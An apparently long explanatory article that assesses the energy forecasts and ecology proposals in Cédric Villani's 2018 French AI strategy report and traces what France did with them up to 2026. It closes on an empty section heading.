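# Cédric Villani on the environmental cost of AI and the use of AI for ecology

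## The 2018 report and its warning about the energy used by computing

Cédric Villani is a French mathematician and former member of parliament. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010, and in 2017 he won a seat in the National Assembly for Essonne, south of Paris. That September Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked him to draw up an artificial intelligence strategy for France and Europe, which Villani delivered in March 2018 as *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. In its fourth part, on ecology, Villani and his team warned that computing was consuming electricity and metals at an unsustainable rate, and they proposed ways to make AI less wasteful and use it to help the environment. By 2026 Villani had become much more pessimistic and called AI's ecological impact "calamitous".

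The mission lasted six months. A full-time team of seven heard from hundreds of experts and gathered ideas from thousands of members of the public through an online platform. They chose health, ecology, transport and defence as the four sectors where the state should concentrate its effort. Villani argued that all four serve the general interest, could give France and Europe a competitive advantage, and need the state to organise them. Part 4 of the mission's report therefore treats ecology as both a market for AI and a constraint on it.

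### The figures and where they came from

At the start of Part 4, Villani wrote that digital energy consumption was growing by 8.5% a year, while world electricity consumption was growing by 2%. By 2030 the digital share of the world's electricity could reach 20% in a moderate scenario or 50% in a pessimistic one, a tenfold rise in 20 years. The digital share of greenhouse gas emissions would rise from 2.5% in 2015 to 5% in 2020, or 2.5 billion tonnes. Reserves of indium, a metal used in flat screens, would last 15 years. By 2040 computation would need more energy than the world produces.

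"Digital" here means phones, computers, televisions, networks and data centres, and the factories that make the equipment. Data centres, the buildings full of servers that store data and run computations, including AI, are only part of this. Many later disputes over these numbers come from confusing data centres with digital technology as a whole.

All but the last of the figures come from a two-page note by Hugues Ferreboeuf, a telecoms engineer who led the digital work of The Shift Project, a French think tank on decarbonising the economy. Ferreboeuf spoke to the mission on 12 October 2017. His note, *Intelligence Artificielle, Numérique et Environnement* (2017), contains the same numbers in nearly the same words, and Villani credited the think tank beneath them. The mission left out Ferreboeuf's best case, in which the digital share in 2030 is only 8%. It also left out his team's latest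 update, which raised future growth to 13% a year and put the share at 15% by 2020.

The remaining figures are inconsistent. If digital consumption grows by 8.5% a year, it increases by a factor of about 5.1 in 20 years (1.085²⁰). Its share of electricity use increases by a factor of about 3.4 ((1.085 ÷ 1.02)²⁰), because total use is also growing, by 2% a year. For the share to rise tenfold in that time, digital consumption would have to grow by about 14.4% a year. Ferreboeuf's 13% would increase the share by a factor of only 7.8.

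The emissions figure has the same problem. A share that doubles in five years grows by nearly 15% a year. If consumption grew by 8.5% a year and everything else stayed roughly steady, a share of 2.5% in 2015 would have risen to a little under 4% in 2020.

### How the 2030 scenarios work

The chart in Ferreboeuf's note has the same values, and almost the same title, as one that two researchers at Huawei's Swedish subsidiary had published two years before. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, put the digital share of world electricity at 8% to 14% in 2010 and at 8%, 21% or 51% in 2030, depending on the scenario. (Going from 8% to 51%, the steepest climb those ranges allow, is still only a little over sixfold.)

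Andrae and Edler made their projections by compounding annual growth rates. For data centres, they started with the amount of data passing through them worldwide in 2010, about 1,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Cisco, which makes network equipment, had forecast that traffic within and between data centres would grow by 23% a year from 2013 to 2018. Andrae and Edler extended that rate to 2030 and added the traffic between data centres and users. In their expected scenario, the total reaches 107,000 exabytes, 76 times the 2010 level.

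They took the electricity used per exabyte in 2010 to be 0.14 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), which gives a total of about 196 TWh for that year. In the expected scenario, the electricity used per exabyte falls by 10% a year until 2022. From then on it falls by only 5% a year in every scenario, because they expected shrinking transistors to bring smaller gains by then. An exabyte in 2030 therefore needs about a fifth of the electricity it needed in 2010. Multiplying 196 TWh by 76 and taking about a fifth of the result gives close to 2,960 TWh. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives 2,967 TWh for this scenario, or 7.5% of world electricity.

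The same sum, with the inputs that Andrae and Edler chose for each scenario, gives a sevenfold spread:

| Scenario | Data traffic in 2030 | Efficiency gain per year, to 2021 | Data-centre electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80,000 exabytes | 15% | about 1,140 TWh |
| Expected | 107,000 exabytes | 10% | about 2,960 TWh |
| Worst | 156,000 exabytes | 5% | about 7,940 TWh |

Traffic differs by a factor of two between the best and worst cases. Most of the remaining difference in energy use comes from efficiency, which is harder to predict than traffic. If engineers kept improving efficiency by 15% a year until 2030, the expected traffic would need only about 580 TWh.

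Andrae and Edler called their worst case for data centres "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought that cost would probably prevent it. They thought the whole sector would likely end up near the average of their best and expected cases, which would be roughly 15% of world electricity. Part 4 described 20% as moderate, alongside a figure of 50%, and gave nothing lower. Andrae has since revised his predictions down, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, though the old figures still circulate without their context.

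### The claims about 2040

In Part 4, Villani cited the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, for the predictions that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces and that demand for data storage would exceed the world's production of silicon. Both predictions come from an appendix to the association's *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), and the one about energy depends on a condition that Part 4 omits.

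The association first extrapolated the world's computing capacity to 2040. It then converted instructions into "bit transitions", the number of times that circuits switch between 0 and 1, using a correlation it had found across 39 chips from 1971 to 2011. It doubled the result to allow for graphics processors and other special-purpose chips. Finally, it multiplied by the energy used per transition, which it set at 10⁻¹⁴ joules, a good value for the systems of 2015, and held constant for the 25 years to 2040.

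On that assumption, the line crosses world energy production by 2040. But the chart also has a line for 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a target considered practical, and a third for the physical minimum, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. When the first line reaches world energy production, the second is at a thousandth of it. The association was asking Washington to fund research into better chips, and the chart showed why that research mattered. Part 4 left out the assumption, so its version reads as a forecast. Power Magazine, an energy trade title, put projected world energy production in 2040 at 8.6 × 10²⁰ joules. Data centres used about 0.2% of that amount in 2025.

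The silicon claim is weaker still. The association expected the world to need at least 3 × 10²⁴ bits of storage in 2040. It assumed flash memory with the cells laid flat in a single layer on a wafer of full thickness, so that each bit takes 1.63 × 10⁻¹² grams of silicon. That comes to about 4.9 billion kilograms (the association printed 2.4 billion), against a projected wafer supply of 24 million kilograms. A few pages later, however, the association calculated that memory could hold about 10¹⁶ bits per cubic centimetre if manufacturers stacked the cells as thinly as possible. At that density, all the data of 2040 would fit in some 700 tonnes of silicon, or 3% of the projected supply. Such stacking was hypothetical, but the calculation shows how much of the predicted shortage came from assuming a flat layout.

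Ferreboeuf's estimate that 15 years of indium remain needs similar care. Such figures normally come from dividing known reserves by current yearly use, and both change. He also noted that consumption had grown sevenfold in ten years. At that pace, a 15-year stock would run out in less than eight years, though new deposits or better recycling would make it last longer. The estimate indicates pressure on supply but does not reliably predict when a shortage would occur. Part 4 is more reliable where it points out that wind and solar equipment needs some of the same metals, so the digital and energy transitions compete for them.

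### How the forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody meters the whole digital sector, so its share of world electricity use has to be estimated, and the estimates vary widely. The network-equipment maker Ericsson puts it at about 4%, and Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, puts it at 9%. Jancovici, the president of The Shift Project, and Ferreboeuf, who wrote the 2017 note, give the highest figure, 11%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of the sector. The Shift Project, for example, counts televisions.

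Even a share of 11% is far below the moderate scenario. Jancovici and Ferreboeuf now put the sector's growth over the past decade or so at around 5% a year, well below the 8.5% in the note. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If both rates hold, the digital share will rise from 11% to about 12% by 2030. The date of a bolder forecast has already passed. In 2017, a Huawei researcher warned of a digital share of up to 20% by 2025, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank in Washington.

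The emissions forecast proved wrong sooner. *Lean ICT* (2019), by the think tank The Shift Project, put the digital share of emissions at 3.7% in 2018 and moved the 2.5% starting point back from 2015 to 2013. Jancovici and Ferreboeuf still give only 4%. Ericsson, which sells the equipment and so has an interest in a low figure, estimates about 780 million tonnes for 2020, less than a third of the 2.5 billion in Part 4.

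The trend for data centres has been different. Citing IEA data, The Shift Project (2025) reports that they consumed 165 TWh in 2014 and 420 TWh in 2024, with consumption growing 7% a year in the first half of the decade and 13% a year in the second. Consumption before 2019 is uncertain. Ifri describes it as stable at around 200 TWh until that year because efficiency gains offset rapidly rising demand, whereas 7% annual growth from 165 TWh would have brought it to about 230 TWh by 2019. The sources largely agree on the years since. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates consumption in 2024 at around 415 TWh, about 1.5% of world electricity, after five years of 12% annual growth.

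The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, estimated that data centres consumed 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Consumption in centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity, which would mean growth of about 14% a year. Shortages of chips, grid connections and capital make a much faster rise less likely in the near term.

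The figure of 950 TWh is less than a third of the expected case in the 2015 scenarios and below even the best case. Andrae and Edler's method overestimated consumption, and Ifri's account of the years before 2019 suggests that this was because efficiency improved faster than they had assumed. The acceleration that Ferreboeuf announced in 2017 did occur about two years later, but in data centres rather than across the whole digital sector. Its rate was 13%, the figure that the mission had left out. In Part 4, Villani also identified the cause, writing that the AI boom was likely to increase the storage and exchange of data, the demand for computing power and the pressure to keep replacing equipment. In 2018, well before chatbots were widely used, few national AI strategies could have relied on much evidence for this.

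### Why efficiency is not enough

Villani argued that making computing more efficient would not necessarily solve the problem, because of the rebound effect, in which people respond to an efficiency gain by consuming more and so lose part or all of it. His example is a household that renovates its home, needs less heat and spends the savings on another product or activity that also uses energy. The effect can also be psychological, as when the renovation eases the owners' conscience about a holiday flight to a remote island.

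The size of a rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that does not happen. Suppose the renovation should save 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the new purchases use 400. The real saving is 600, and the rebound is 40%. If the rebound is above 100%, total consumption is higher than it would have been without the renovation. Ferreboeuf told the mission that in digital technology rebound effects had so far outweighed the gains from innovation. He gave remote work as an example of a saving much smaller than intuition suggests, since it might cut greenhouse gas emissions by 0.1% to 1%.

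AI has since become an example of efficiency and consumption rising together. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres still rose by half in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to answering users, they would have received at least 15 times as much output as in 2024, measured in tasks of the same kind. The number of active users roughly tripled, and much of the remaining growth probably came from training new models and from heavier uses such as video generation and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

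The rebound effect's share of this growth is hard to determine. The term covers only the extra use that efficiency itself caused, by making AI cheaper or new applications possible. Some of the growth would have come anyway, because the models became more capable and companies invested heavily in them. The IEA does not separate the two. Whatever the rebound's share, a tenfold gain in efficiency did not reduce consumption, and Villani's argument rests on that fact.

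Villani wrote that AI could manage energy and other resources more efficiently, and for that very reason could spare people from rethinking how they grow and consume, leaving consumption as high as before or higher. He called for more frugal models of technology and of the economy. The French policy term for this is *sobriété* (sobriety), which means reducing demand instead of meeting the same demand with less energy. A year later, the think tank The Shift Project estimated that sobriety could cut the growth of digital energy consumption from 9% a year to 1.5%, even if data-centre traffic kept rising by 17% a year. People and organisations would have to buy less powerful equipment, keep it longer and cut back on unnecessary energy-hungry uses. Consumption would still grow, and the think tank conceded that reducing it would take further effort.

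## What the report proposed

Villani grouped his proposals in Part 4 under diplomacy, research, lower-energy computing and open data. Most would have the state fund research, publish information or reward greener suppliers. None would limit how much computing anyone does, although he warned in the same chapter that efficiency alone might not reduce consumption.

On diplomacy, Villani wanted France to propose a study of how AI helps or hinders the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that member states set themselves for 2030. He wrote that no other country had started such research. France would also raise the subject in the G7, whose presidency it was about to take, and propose a major event along the lines of COP21, the 2015 conference at which governments adopted the Paris climate agreement. The comparison is generous, because Villani's event would showcase exemplary projects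 rather than negotiate a treaty.

### Research on oceans, weather and storage

Villani wanted AI researchers to work with scientists who study energy and materials. They would meet in the network of AI institutes he proposed in Part 2, or at existing centres for environmental research.

His most convincing example is Tara Oceans, a series of expeditions that has sampled marine life, from viruses to animals, since 2008. By 2018 it had produced more than 90 terabytes of DNA data and 30 terabytes of plankton images, all free to download and far too much for people to sort by hand. Villani expected biologists to monitor fish stocks, water quality and invasive species with the same combination of sequencing and fast imaging, and to use AI to process the results.

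The state would issue calls for projects on weather and climate. Forecasters conventionally solve differential equations that describe the physics of the atmosphere. Villani thought AI might predict the weather without these equations, and could combine the usual measurements with new ones from connected cars and weather stations. Farmers, transport operators and importers who need to forecast harvests would benefit.

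DNA storage was much more speculative. It translates a file's ones and zeros into the four chemical letters of DNA. A laboratory then synthesises the strands, and a sequencing machine reads them back. Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about two megabytes of files this way in *DNA Fountain enables a robust and efficient storage architecture* (2017) and recovered everything without error. Their method could pack 215 petabytes into a gram, according to Columbia's Data Science Institute in *New Coding Strategy Maximizes Data-Storage Capacity of DNA Molecules*. Villani compared this with a one-gram Samsung chip that held 512 gigabytes and put the ratio at more than a million, but it is about 420,000.

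That slip matters less than his conclusion that DNA could cut emissions and remove the need for huge data centres. DNA keeps data without electricity, but the whole system may still need a lot of energy, depending on how people write and read the data, as Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage*. The usual chemistry for writing DNA takes four to ten minutes per letter and uses large volumes of flammable, corrosive solvents, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*. A strand of 200 letters, the length that Erlich and Zielinski used, would take between 13 and 33 hours, though a machine can build many strands at once.

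Cost is another obstacle, as Villani acknowledged. Erlich and Zielinski paid $7,000 to write their two megabytes and $2,000 to read them. *Directed assembly* puts the cost of writing at $70 million or more per terabyte, and *Large‐Scale Distribution of Physical Data Using DNA‐of‐Things Technology in Newspaper Printing* puts it at about $500 per megabyte, or $500 million per terabyte. Magnetic tape costs $16 per terabyte. Microsoft's researchers expected to have a working system by the end of the 2010s, but in November 2026 Luo and colleagues were still describing what the field needed to do to make practical ones. They consider DNA promising for archives that people rarely open. AI data centres use most of their electricity to process data, and DNA storage would not change that.

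### A public calculator for digital footprints

Villani also wanted people to be able to see the environmental impact of their digital services. ADEME, the French public agency for the environment and energy management, would study existing experimental tools and use them to build a national database. A public website would then let anyone compare equipment, software and services, including chatbots, image recognition and personalised recommendations. Businesses could use the same data to assess their suppliers, which Villani hoped would help smaller operators compete with the best-known ones. He cited GreenIT.fr and a French group for responsible digital design, whose tools had cut the footprint of one service by a third.

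Such a calculator needs information that only the companies have. To estimate the footprint of a chatbot's reply, ADEME would have to know roughly how large the model is, what hardware runs it and where the electricity comes from. Villani proposed incentives for companies to publish technical specifications in a standard format, but he did not specify the incentives or propose making publication compulsory. The companies with the worst figures would have had the least reason to publish them. A comparison site can also steer people towards a service with a smaller footprint without reducing how much they use it.

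### Chips modelled on the brain

AI runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small processing units working in parallel. Villani wrote that GPUs might use less energy than ordinary processors for the same calculation, but still consumed a great deal. He added that few researchers had studied the environmental impact of this consumption. He wanted the state to bring chip makers and researchers together to find alternatives, and referred readers to his discussion of neuromorphic chips in Part 1.

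A neuromorphic chip is a processor modelled on how the brain is organised. In a conventional processor, moving data between the memory and the units that calculate uses the most energy. Neuromorphic chips keep memory and calculation as close together as possible. They also calculate less precisely, for instance using numbers only a few bits long, because neural networks can tolerate small errors that would be unacceptable in accounting.

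As evidence, Villani cited TrueNorth, an IBM chip that draws 20 milliwatts per square centimetre when it runs neural networks, compared with 100 watts for conventional computers. This 5,000-fold difference is in power per unit of area, but the energy a task needs also depends on the chip's size and how long the task takes. If a conventional chip of the same size finished the task 5,000 times sooner, the two would use the same amount of energy. A fair comparison would give the joules each chip needs for the same task at the same accuracy.

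Villani noted that the TrueNorth chip ran only networks trained on other machines. He suggested making training on such chips the subject of an innovation challenge, a state-run competition with a large prize. Another challenge could be to build an AI supercomputer from European technology alone, which he thought might suit a future European agency inspired by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Sovereignty was as much a motive as ecology, since European companies had given up making advanced digital processors. China had shown that clever design could make up for older manufacturing technology. Its Sunway TaihuLight, built entirely from Chinese components, ranked among the world's leading supercomputers for both speed and energy efficiency.

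### Greener data centres

For data centres, Villani proposed an ecological label for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing over the internet. The environment ministry would manage the label with the minister for digital affairs, and it could bring tax advantages. Public bodies would favour labelled providers, using a 2016 decree on public procurement. This could give providers some incentive to earn the label, since the French state and local authorities spend close to €70 billion a year on purchases, although only a small part goes on computing. Villani also argued that large shared data centres waste less energy than many small ones.

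To show what AI could contribute, he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had raised the energy efficiency of its data centres by 15% in 2016. The original announcement, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), reported a more modest result from a test at one working data centre. Neural networks learned from thousands of sensors how temperatures, pump speeds and other settings affect energy use, and other networks predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead to make sure the recommended settings were safe. The system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The total energy overhead fell by less, 15%, because some of it has nothing to do with cooling.

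Overhead means everything except the computing equipment itself. The industry measures it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.12, every 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of computing needs another 12 for cooling, power conversion and the like. Google (2018) reported that its average had been 1.12 or lower since 2013, against an industry average of 1.7. By 2024 the figures were 1.09 and 1.56, according to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*. A 15% cut in overhead would save the following:

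| Data centre | PUE | Overhead per 100 kWh of computing | Overhead after the cut | Saving in total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google average, 2013 onwards (at most) | 1.12 | 12 kWh | 10.2 kWh | 1.6% |
| Industry average, 2017 | 1.70 | 70 kWh | 59.5 kWh | 6.2% |
| Google average, 2024 | 1.09 | 9 kWh | 7.7 kWh | 1.2% |
| Industry average, 2024 | 1.56 | 56 kWh | 47.6 kWh | 5.4% |

Evans and Gao did not give the test site's PUE, so the 1.6% is an illustration. Still, at a PUE of 1.12 the overhead is less than 11% of the total, so even eliminating cooling could not have saved 15%. The technique is more useful at older, less efficient sites. At Google's present PUE, eliminating all overhead would save about 8%, or roughly half a year's growth at the 17% rate that the world's data centres recorded in 2025.

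Villani also recommended open hardware, meaning designs that anyone may use and improve. His model was the Open Compute project, which Facebook founded in 2011 with Intel and other partners. Facebook announced that the project had made it 38% more energy-efficient, cut operating costs by up to 24% and saved $2 billion on infrastructure in three years. If 38% means that much more computing per kilowatt-hour, the same work needs about 28% less electricity. That is a far larger gain than DeepMind's, because it affects the servers as well as the cooling. But the $2 billion saved could also pay for many new servers, the kind of rebound Villani had warned about.

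### Reusing the heat

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses ends up as heat. Villani wanted the state to help local authorities plan ways of using this heat and find investment for them. He cited the data centre of the bank Natixis in Marne-la-Vallée, east of Paris, which supplied water at 55 °C to a new district and a water sports centre. He also cited the company Stimergy, which put servers in basements to heat the buildings' water. It recovered one megawatt-hour per server per year, or 60% of the heat. Villani concluded that this reduced the servers' energy consumption by more than half.

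Reusing a server's heat does not reduce the electricity the server uses. If one MWh a year is 60% of its heat, the server uses about 1.67 MWh of electricity a year, whether or not anyone uses the warm water. According to the European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform, the savings come from the building needing less energy to heat its water and the operator needing no separate cooling system. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's technical sheet for servers that heat water sets a maximum PUE of 1.15 and a separate maximum of 0.20 for energy reuse effectiveness (ERE). To calculate the ERE, engineers subtract the reused heat from the total electricity, including what the servers use, and divide the result by the computing equipment's consumption. At both limits, an installation whose servers use 100 kWh draws 115 kWh from the grid and passes on 95 kWh as heat.

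Stimergy's largest showcase is the Butte-aux-Cailles swimming pool in Paris. Six 8-kilowatt boilers running all year would use about 420 MWh, and 60% of that is about 250 MWh, which matches the yearly saving in DatacenterDynamics' *Stimergy's edge platform used to heat French public pool*. The article also reports that the 100 servers covered 20% of the heat needed and avoided 45 tons of emissions a year. That works out at 180 grams per kilowatt-hour of heat, but the figure depends on what the servers replace. In Geneva, data-centre heat replaces some heat from gas boilers, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy. The benefit is smaller where a building already has low-carbon heating.

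Villani expected the amount of recovered heat to grow from a low base, but it remains low. The French energy consultancy Manergy (2025) estimates that users recover only a few per cent of the heat from data centres. Only large French cities have heating networks to carry it, according to The Connexion's *Toulouse data centre's excess heat to warm 27 buildings*. Stimergy's project no longer seems to be running, according to the European Circular Economy Stakeholder Platform's *Stimergy*.

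### Opening environmental data

AI systems learn from data, and French public bodies held a lot of it. Villani wanted them to release their data on weather, farming, transport, energy, biodiversity, climate, waste, land ownership and the energy performance of buildings, ideally before 2019, which left them about nine months. He cited OpenSolarMap, a project that combined land-registry data with satellite images and contributions from volunteers, as proof that even the most traditional databases could be valuable. Companies might use the data to plan renovations or recycle waste, and researchers might use it to improve flood and pollution warnings.

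He was more cautious about private data. Companies would open some of it for specific projects in their sector, and the state would offer incentives to large French groups in fields such as water and waste. He also worried that foreign companies would use public data on housing and energy to take over those markets. This concern is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because foreign companies such as Google could also use any data that was open to everyone.

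Villani asked ministries and local authorities to review their climate, waste and transport plans for places where AI could help, and to involve AI specialists in writing new ones. He proposed dedicated programmes for transport and agriculture, but not for energy. He saw enormous potential for AI in energy but thought the economics of the sector made a special public initiative less of a priority.

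### More computing, less energy

The energy a country uses for computing is the amount of computing it does multiplied by the energy each unit needs. The chips, label and open hardware that Villani proposed would all reduce the energy per unit. Yet he had called for "a paradigm shift toward a more energy-efficient collective growth", and had argued that efficiency gains could leave consumption as high as before. Of his measures, only the public calculator, which relied on people's goodwill, might have persuaded them to do less computing.

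In Part 2, he asked for more computing. He promised the new AI institutes "access to virtually unlimited computing means" so that they could compete with the big technology companies. The state would build a supercomputer for AI, free for French researchers and their industrial partners on joint projects, and negotiate a cloud computing package for work that did not need a supercomputer. He set no electricity budget or efficiency requirement for either. Free access also removes one reason to economise, since researchers pay nothing extra to repeat an experiment.

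The two aims are partly compatible. A shared machine can replace many small, inefficient ones, and Villani noted that most AI research needs a few dozen GPUs, with only rare projects needing thousands. Public research was also a small part of the world's computing. But he did not estimate how much extra electricity his plans would need or how much his green measures might save, so readers could not tell from the report whether the savings would outweigh the extra use.

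There was a good case for incentives in 2018. *Data centers get fit on efficiency* (Hölzle, 2016) cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that better efficiency had kept data centres' energy use almost flat for five years while demand for computing grew hugely. Hölzle was a Google executive, but the laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, and Ifri also estimated that consumption worldwide was stable until 2019. A French cap would also have been easy to escape. The largest cloud companies were American and Chinese, and they could have served French customers from abroad, perhaps with dirtier electricity, while the cap held back OVH, the one European provider that Villani's experts thought could compete internationally. A government that cannot yet measure the footprint of digital services is poorly placed to ration them, so ADEME's database is a sensible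 place to start.

This case is weak because it assumed efficiency would keep pace with demand. Hölzle wrote that Google got 3.5 times as much computing from the same electricity after five years. According to the Sustainable AI Coalition (2025), the computing needed to train AI models has been growing fifteenfold every two years, which would be nearly 900-fold in five. Training is only part of what data centres do, and chips have improved since 2016, but the gap is too wide for better cooling or a green label to close. The most powerful data centre in France has a capacity of 250 megawatts, and the electricity company EDF now measures the connections planned for future data centres in gigawatts (*Énergies des territoires*, 2025).

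Instead of choosing between incentives and a national cap, Villani could have set an electricity budget for the supercomputer and cloud services that the state was going to pay for. This would not have driven companies abroad, and it would have tested whether researchers could do good work within a limit.

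## What France did with the proposals, 2018 to 2026

President Emmanuel Macron launched a national AI strategy in the same month as Villani's report, but the report's chapter on ecology seems to have had little effect on how the state spent its research money. The best evidence is *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2024 opinion for the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the government and parliament. Tatot and Vermot Desroches (2024), who drafted it, recalled Villani's call to bring chip makers and researchers together. They concluded that, six years later, researchers had done only marginal work on frugal AI, the French term for AI that people use only where they need it and design to consume few resources. A 2021 government roadmap had a part on frugality, but too few projects had started. In 2023 the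 Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had also recommended that the strategy's research programmes take more account of the environment.

The state did more about digital technology in general. In November 2021 parliament passed a bill from Senator Patrick Chaize and several colleagues on the sector's environmental footprint. The law has no special rules for AI, but it tied a reduced electricity tax for data centres to environmental conditions, such as reusing heat and limiting water use. This is close to the tax advantage Villani had wanted for greener cloud providers.

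### Measuring the footprint

ADEME could not easily build the calculator that Villani wanted, because it first needed figures. In January 2022 it worked with Arcep, the telecoms regulator, to publish a study of the whole digital sector. According to Tatot and Vermot Desroches, energy use accounted for about 64% of the sector's environmental impact and the depletion of minerals and metals for 27%. Screens, phones and other devices caused between 65% and 90% of the impact, depending on the indicator. The impact of data centres looked minor, partly because the study counted only those in France. In January 2025 ADEME added the foreign data centres that serve French users, and their share of the sector's carbon footprint rose from 16% to 46%.

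No equivalent assessment existed for AI when the council adopted its opinion in September 2024. A proper one would have to cover devices, networks and data centres from manufacture to disposal, and count water and metals as well as carbon. AI is technically hard to separate from other digital uses of the same equipment. The large AI companies had also stopped publishing precise data on their data centres once generative AI became popular.

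The council recommended an "Ecoscore" for AI systems, which ADEME could run, so that people and companies could choose the least wasteful ones. This is essentially Villani's calculator, and the council cited the same two French groups as examples to follow. But it would require companies to disclose what they consume, whereas Villani had offered them incentives. A public site for comparing chatbots, compar:IA, has since put part of the original idea into practice. The culture ministry launched it in 2024, and it shows users an estimate of the energy used for each answer. For models whose makers keep their size secret, the estimate relies on guesses about the model.

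The council badly needed better figures on AI's energy use than the ones it had. It put AI at less than 0.03% of the world's energy consumption, based on an estimate of 4.5 gigawatt-hours by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. That percentage is correct only if the estimate is 4.5 gigawatts of continuous power, which comes to about 39 TWh a year, or 0.023% of the 170,000 TWh of energy that the world uses. That total includes oil, gas and coal burned directly. AI's share of electricity alone would be about six times higher, at roughly 0.14%.

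Elsewhere, the council said that a doubling of data centres could raise their share of world electricity from 1% to 13%, and attributed the estimate to the International Energy Agency. If everything else stayed the same, a doubling would raise the share to about 2%. The council also repeated Villani's mistake about DeepMind's savings in Google's data centres.

### Frugal AI

By 2025 frugality had become the official theme of French policy on AI and the environment. The Ministry of Ecological Transition was leading 12 local demonstrator projects on matters such as transport, pollution and water scarcity, according to its *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). In June 2024 France had also published a general framework for frugal AI, which the ministry drew up with about 100 companies, associations, researchers and public bodies.

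The framework distinguishes a frugal service from one that is merely efficient. Designers must first show that they need AI rather than a less demanding tool. They then reduce the resources the system consumes and question whether its use is compatible with the planet's limits. Villani had made the same distinction between sobriety and efficiency in 2018, but without a procedure for applying it.

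Tatot and Vermot Desroches give some practical examples. Pl@ntNet, an application that identifies plants from photographs, retrains its model monthly instead of daily or weekly to save energy. Odevia, a traffic-management system, estimates the number of vehicles from the location data of phones and cars, so cities do not have to make and maintain new road sensors. The Shift Project has a method for checking whether a "smart" device saves more energy than it uses. By this method, lamps that adjust to the presence of people produce a net energy saving in offices but not in homes.

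The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that expects to earn more from a larger model has little reason to ask whether it needs one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not fill the gap, since it mostly deals with other risks and leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

The council went further in one respect, suggesting that companies and public bodies aim for "global environmental neutrality", meaning that the environmental benefits and harms of all their AI systems would balance out across a company, an institution or a territory. They would first avoid unnecessary uses, then reduce the impact of the others, and finally offset what was left. This proposal comes closer than any other French proposal since 2018 to a limit on AI's total impact. Without reliable measurements, however, a company could claim large savings from its useful systems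 and use them to offset the consumption of all the others.

Competition might push firms to use less energy where regulation does not. The Autorité de la concurrence (2025), France's competition regulator, argues that frugal AI could let smaller firms challenge the largest ones, provided no company's conduct prevents it. Energy is a significant part of a data centre's running costs, so a firm that needs less of it can charge less, though the rebound effect would still apply.

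### From a climate-style summit to a coalition

In 2024, the council repeated Villani's diplomatic proposals almost unchanged. Its first recommendation was that France propose a study of the Sustainable Development Goals and an event modelled on COP21. It did not credit Villani for either idea, and it repeated his statement that no other country had begun such a study. The recommendation suggests that France had not carried out the proposals in the previous six years.

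The council suggested France's upcoming AI summit, to be held in Paris in February 2025, as a venue. At the summit, France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technologies) launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations.

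Nvidia, IBM, Mistral AI, the Chinese company Baidu and The Shift Project joined the coalition. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are not on the founding list, so it began without most of the companies that decide how much computing AI uses. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is among the ten supporters.

Its partners promised dialogue and joint projects but set no targets for electricity use or emissions. The most useful result so far may be a roadmap for common standards, written by more than 30 organisations to help the main standards bodies measure AI's impact in compatible ways. The International Energy Agency also launched an observatory on energy and AI. In a competition before the summit, more than 60 teams built models to detect climate disinformation, fire risk or illegal deforestation while keeping their energy use low. The competition resembles the showcase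 Villani had in mind, although the French Ministry of Ecological Transition does not mention his report.

### Labels, heat and open data

The closest equivalent to Villani's green cloud label is a sustainability rating for data centres that the EU is developing. The council wanted developers to use it from the start of each project. The UN Environment Programme also planned a guide to help public and private buyers choose energy-efficient data centres, which would also use procurement as an incentive.

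Heat reuse has advanced furthest in law. Since 2023 an EU directive has required member states to make data centres above one megawatt use their waste heat, unless the operator can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. Villani had only proposed helping local authorities plan for heat reuse. The exemption matters in France because few towns have a heating network nearby. In 2024 the council was still recommending that developers plan for heat recovery from the outset.

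The national mapping agency made its data free in January 2021, two years after Villani's target, and the weather service, Météo-France, followed in January 2024. In 2024 the council was still asking for compatible systems that would let organisations pool privately held data. It shared Villani's worry that dominant companies would capture the benefits, and added that insurers might use the data to adjust their premiums.

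### The turn to scale

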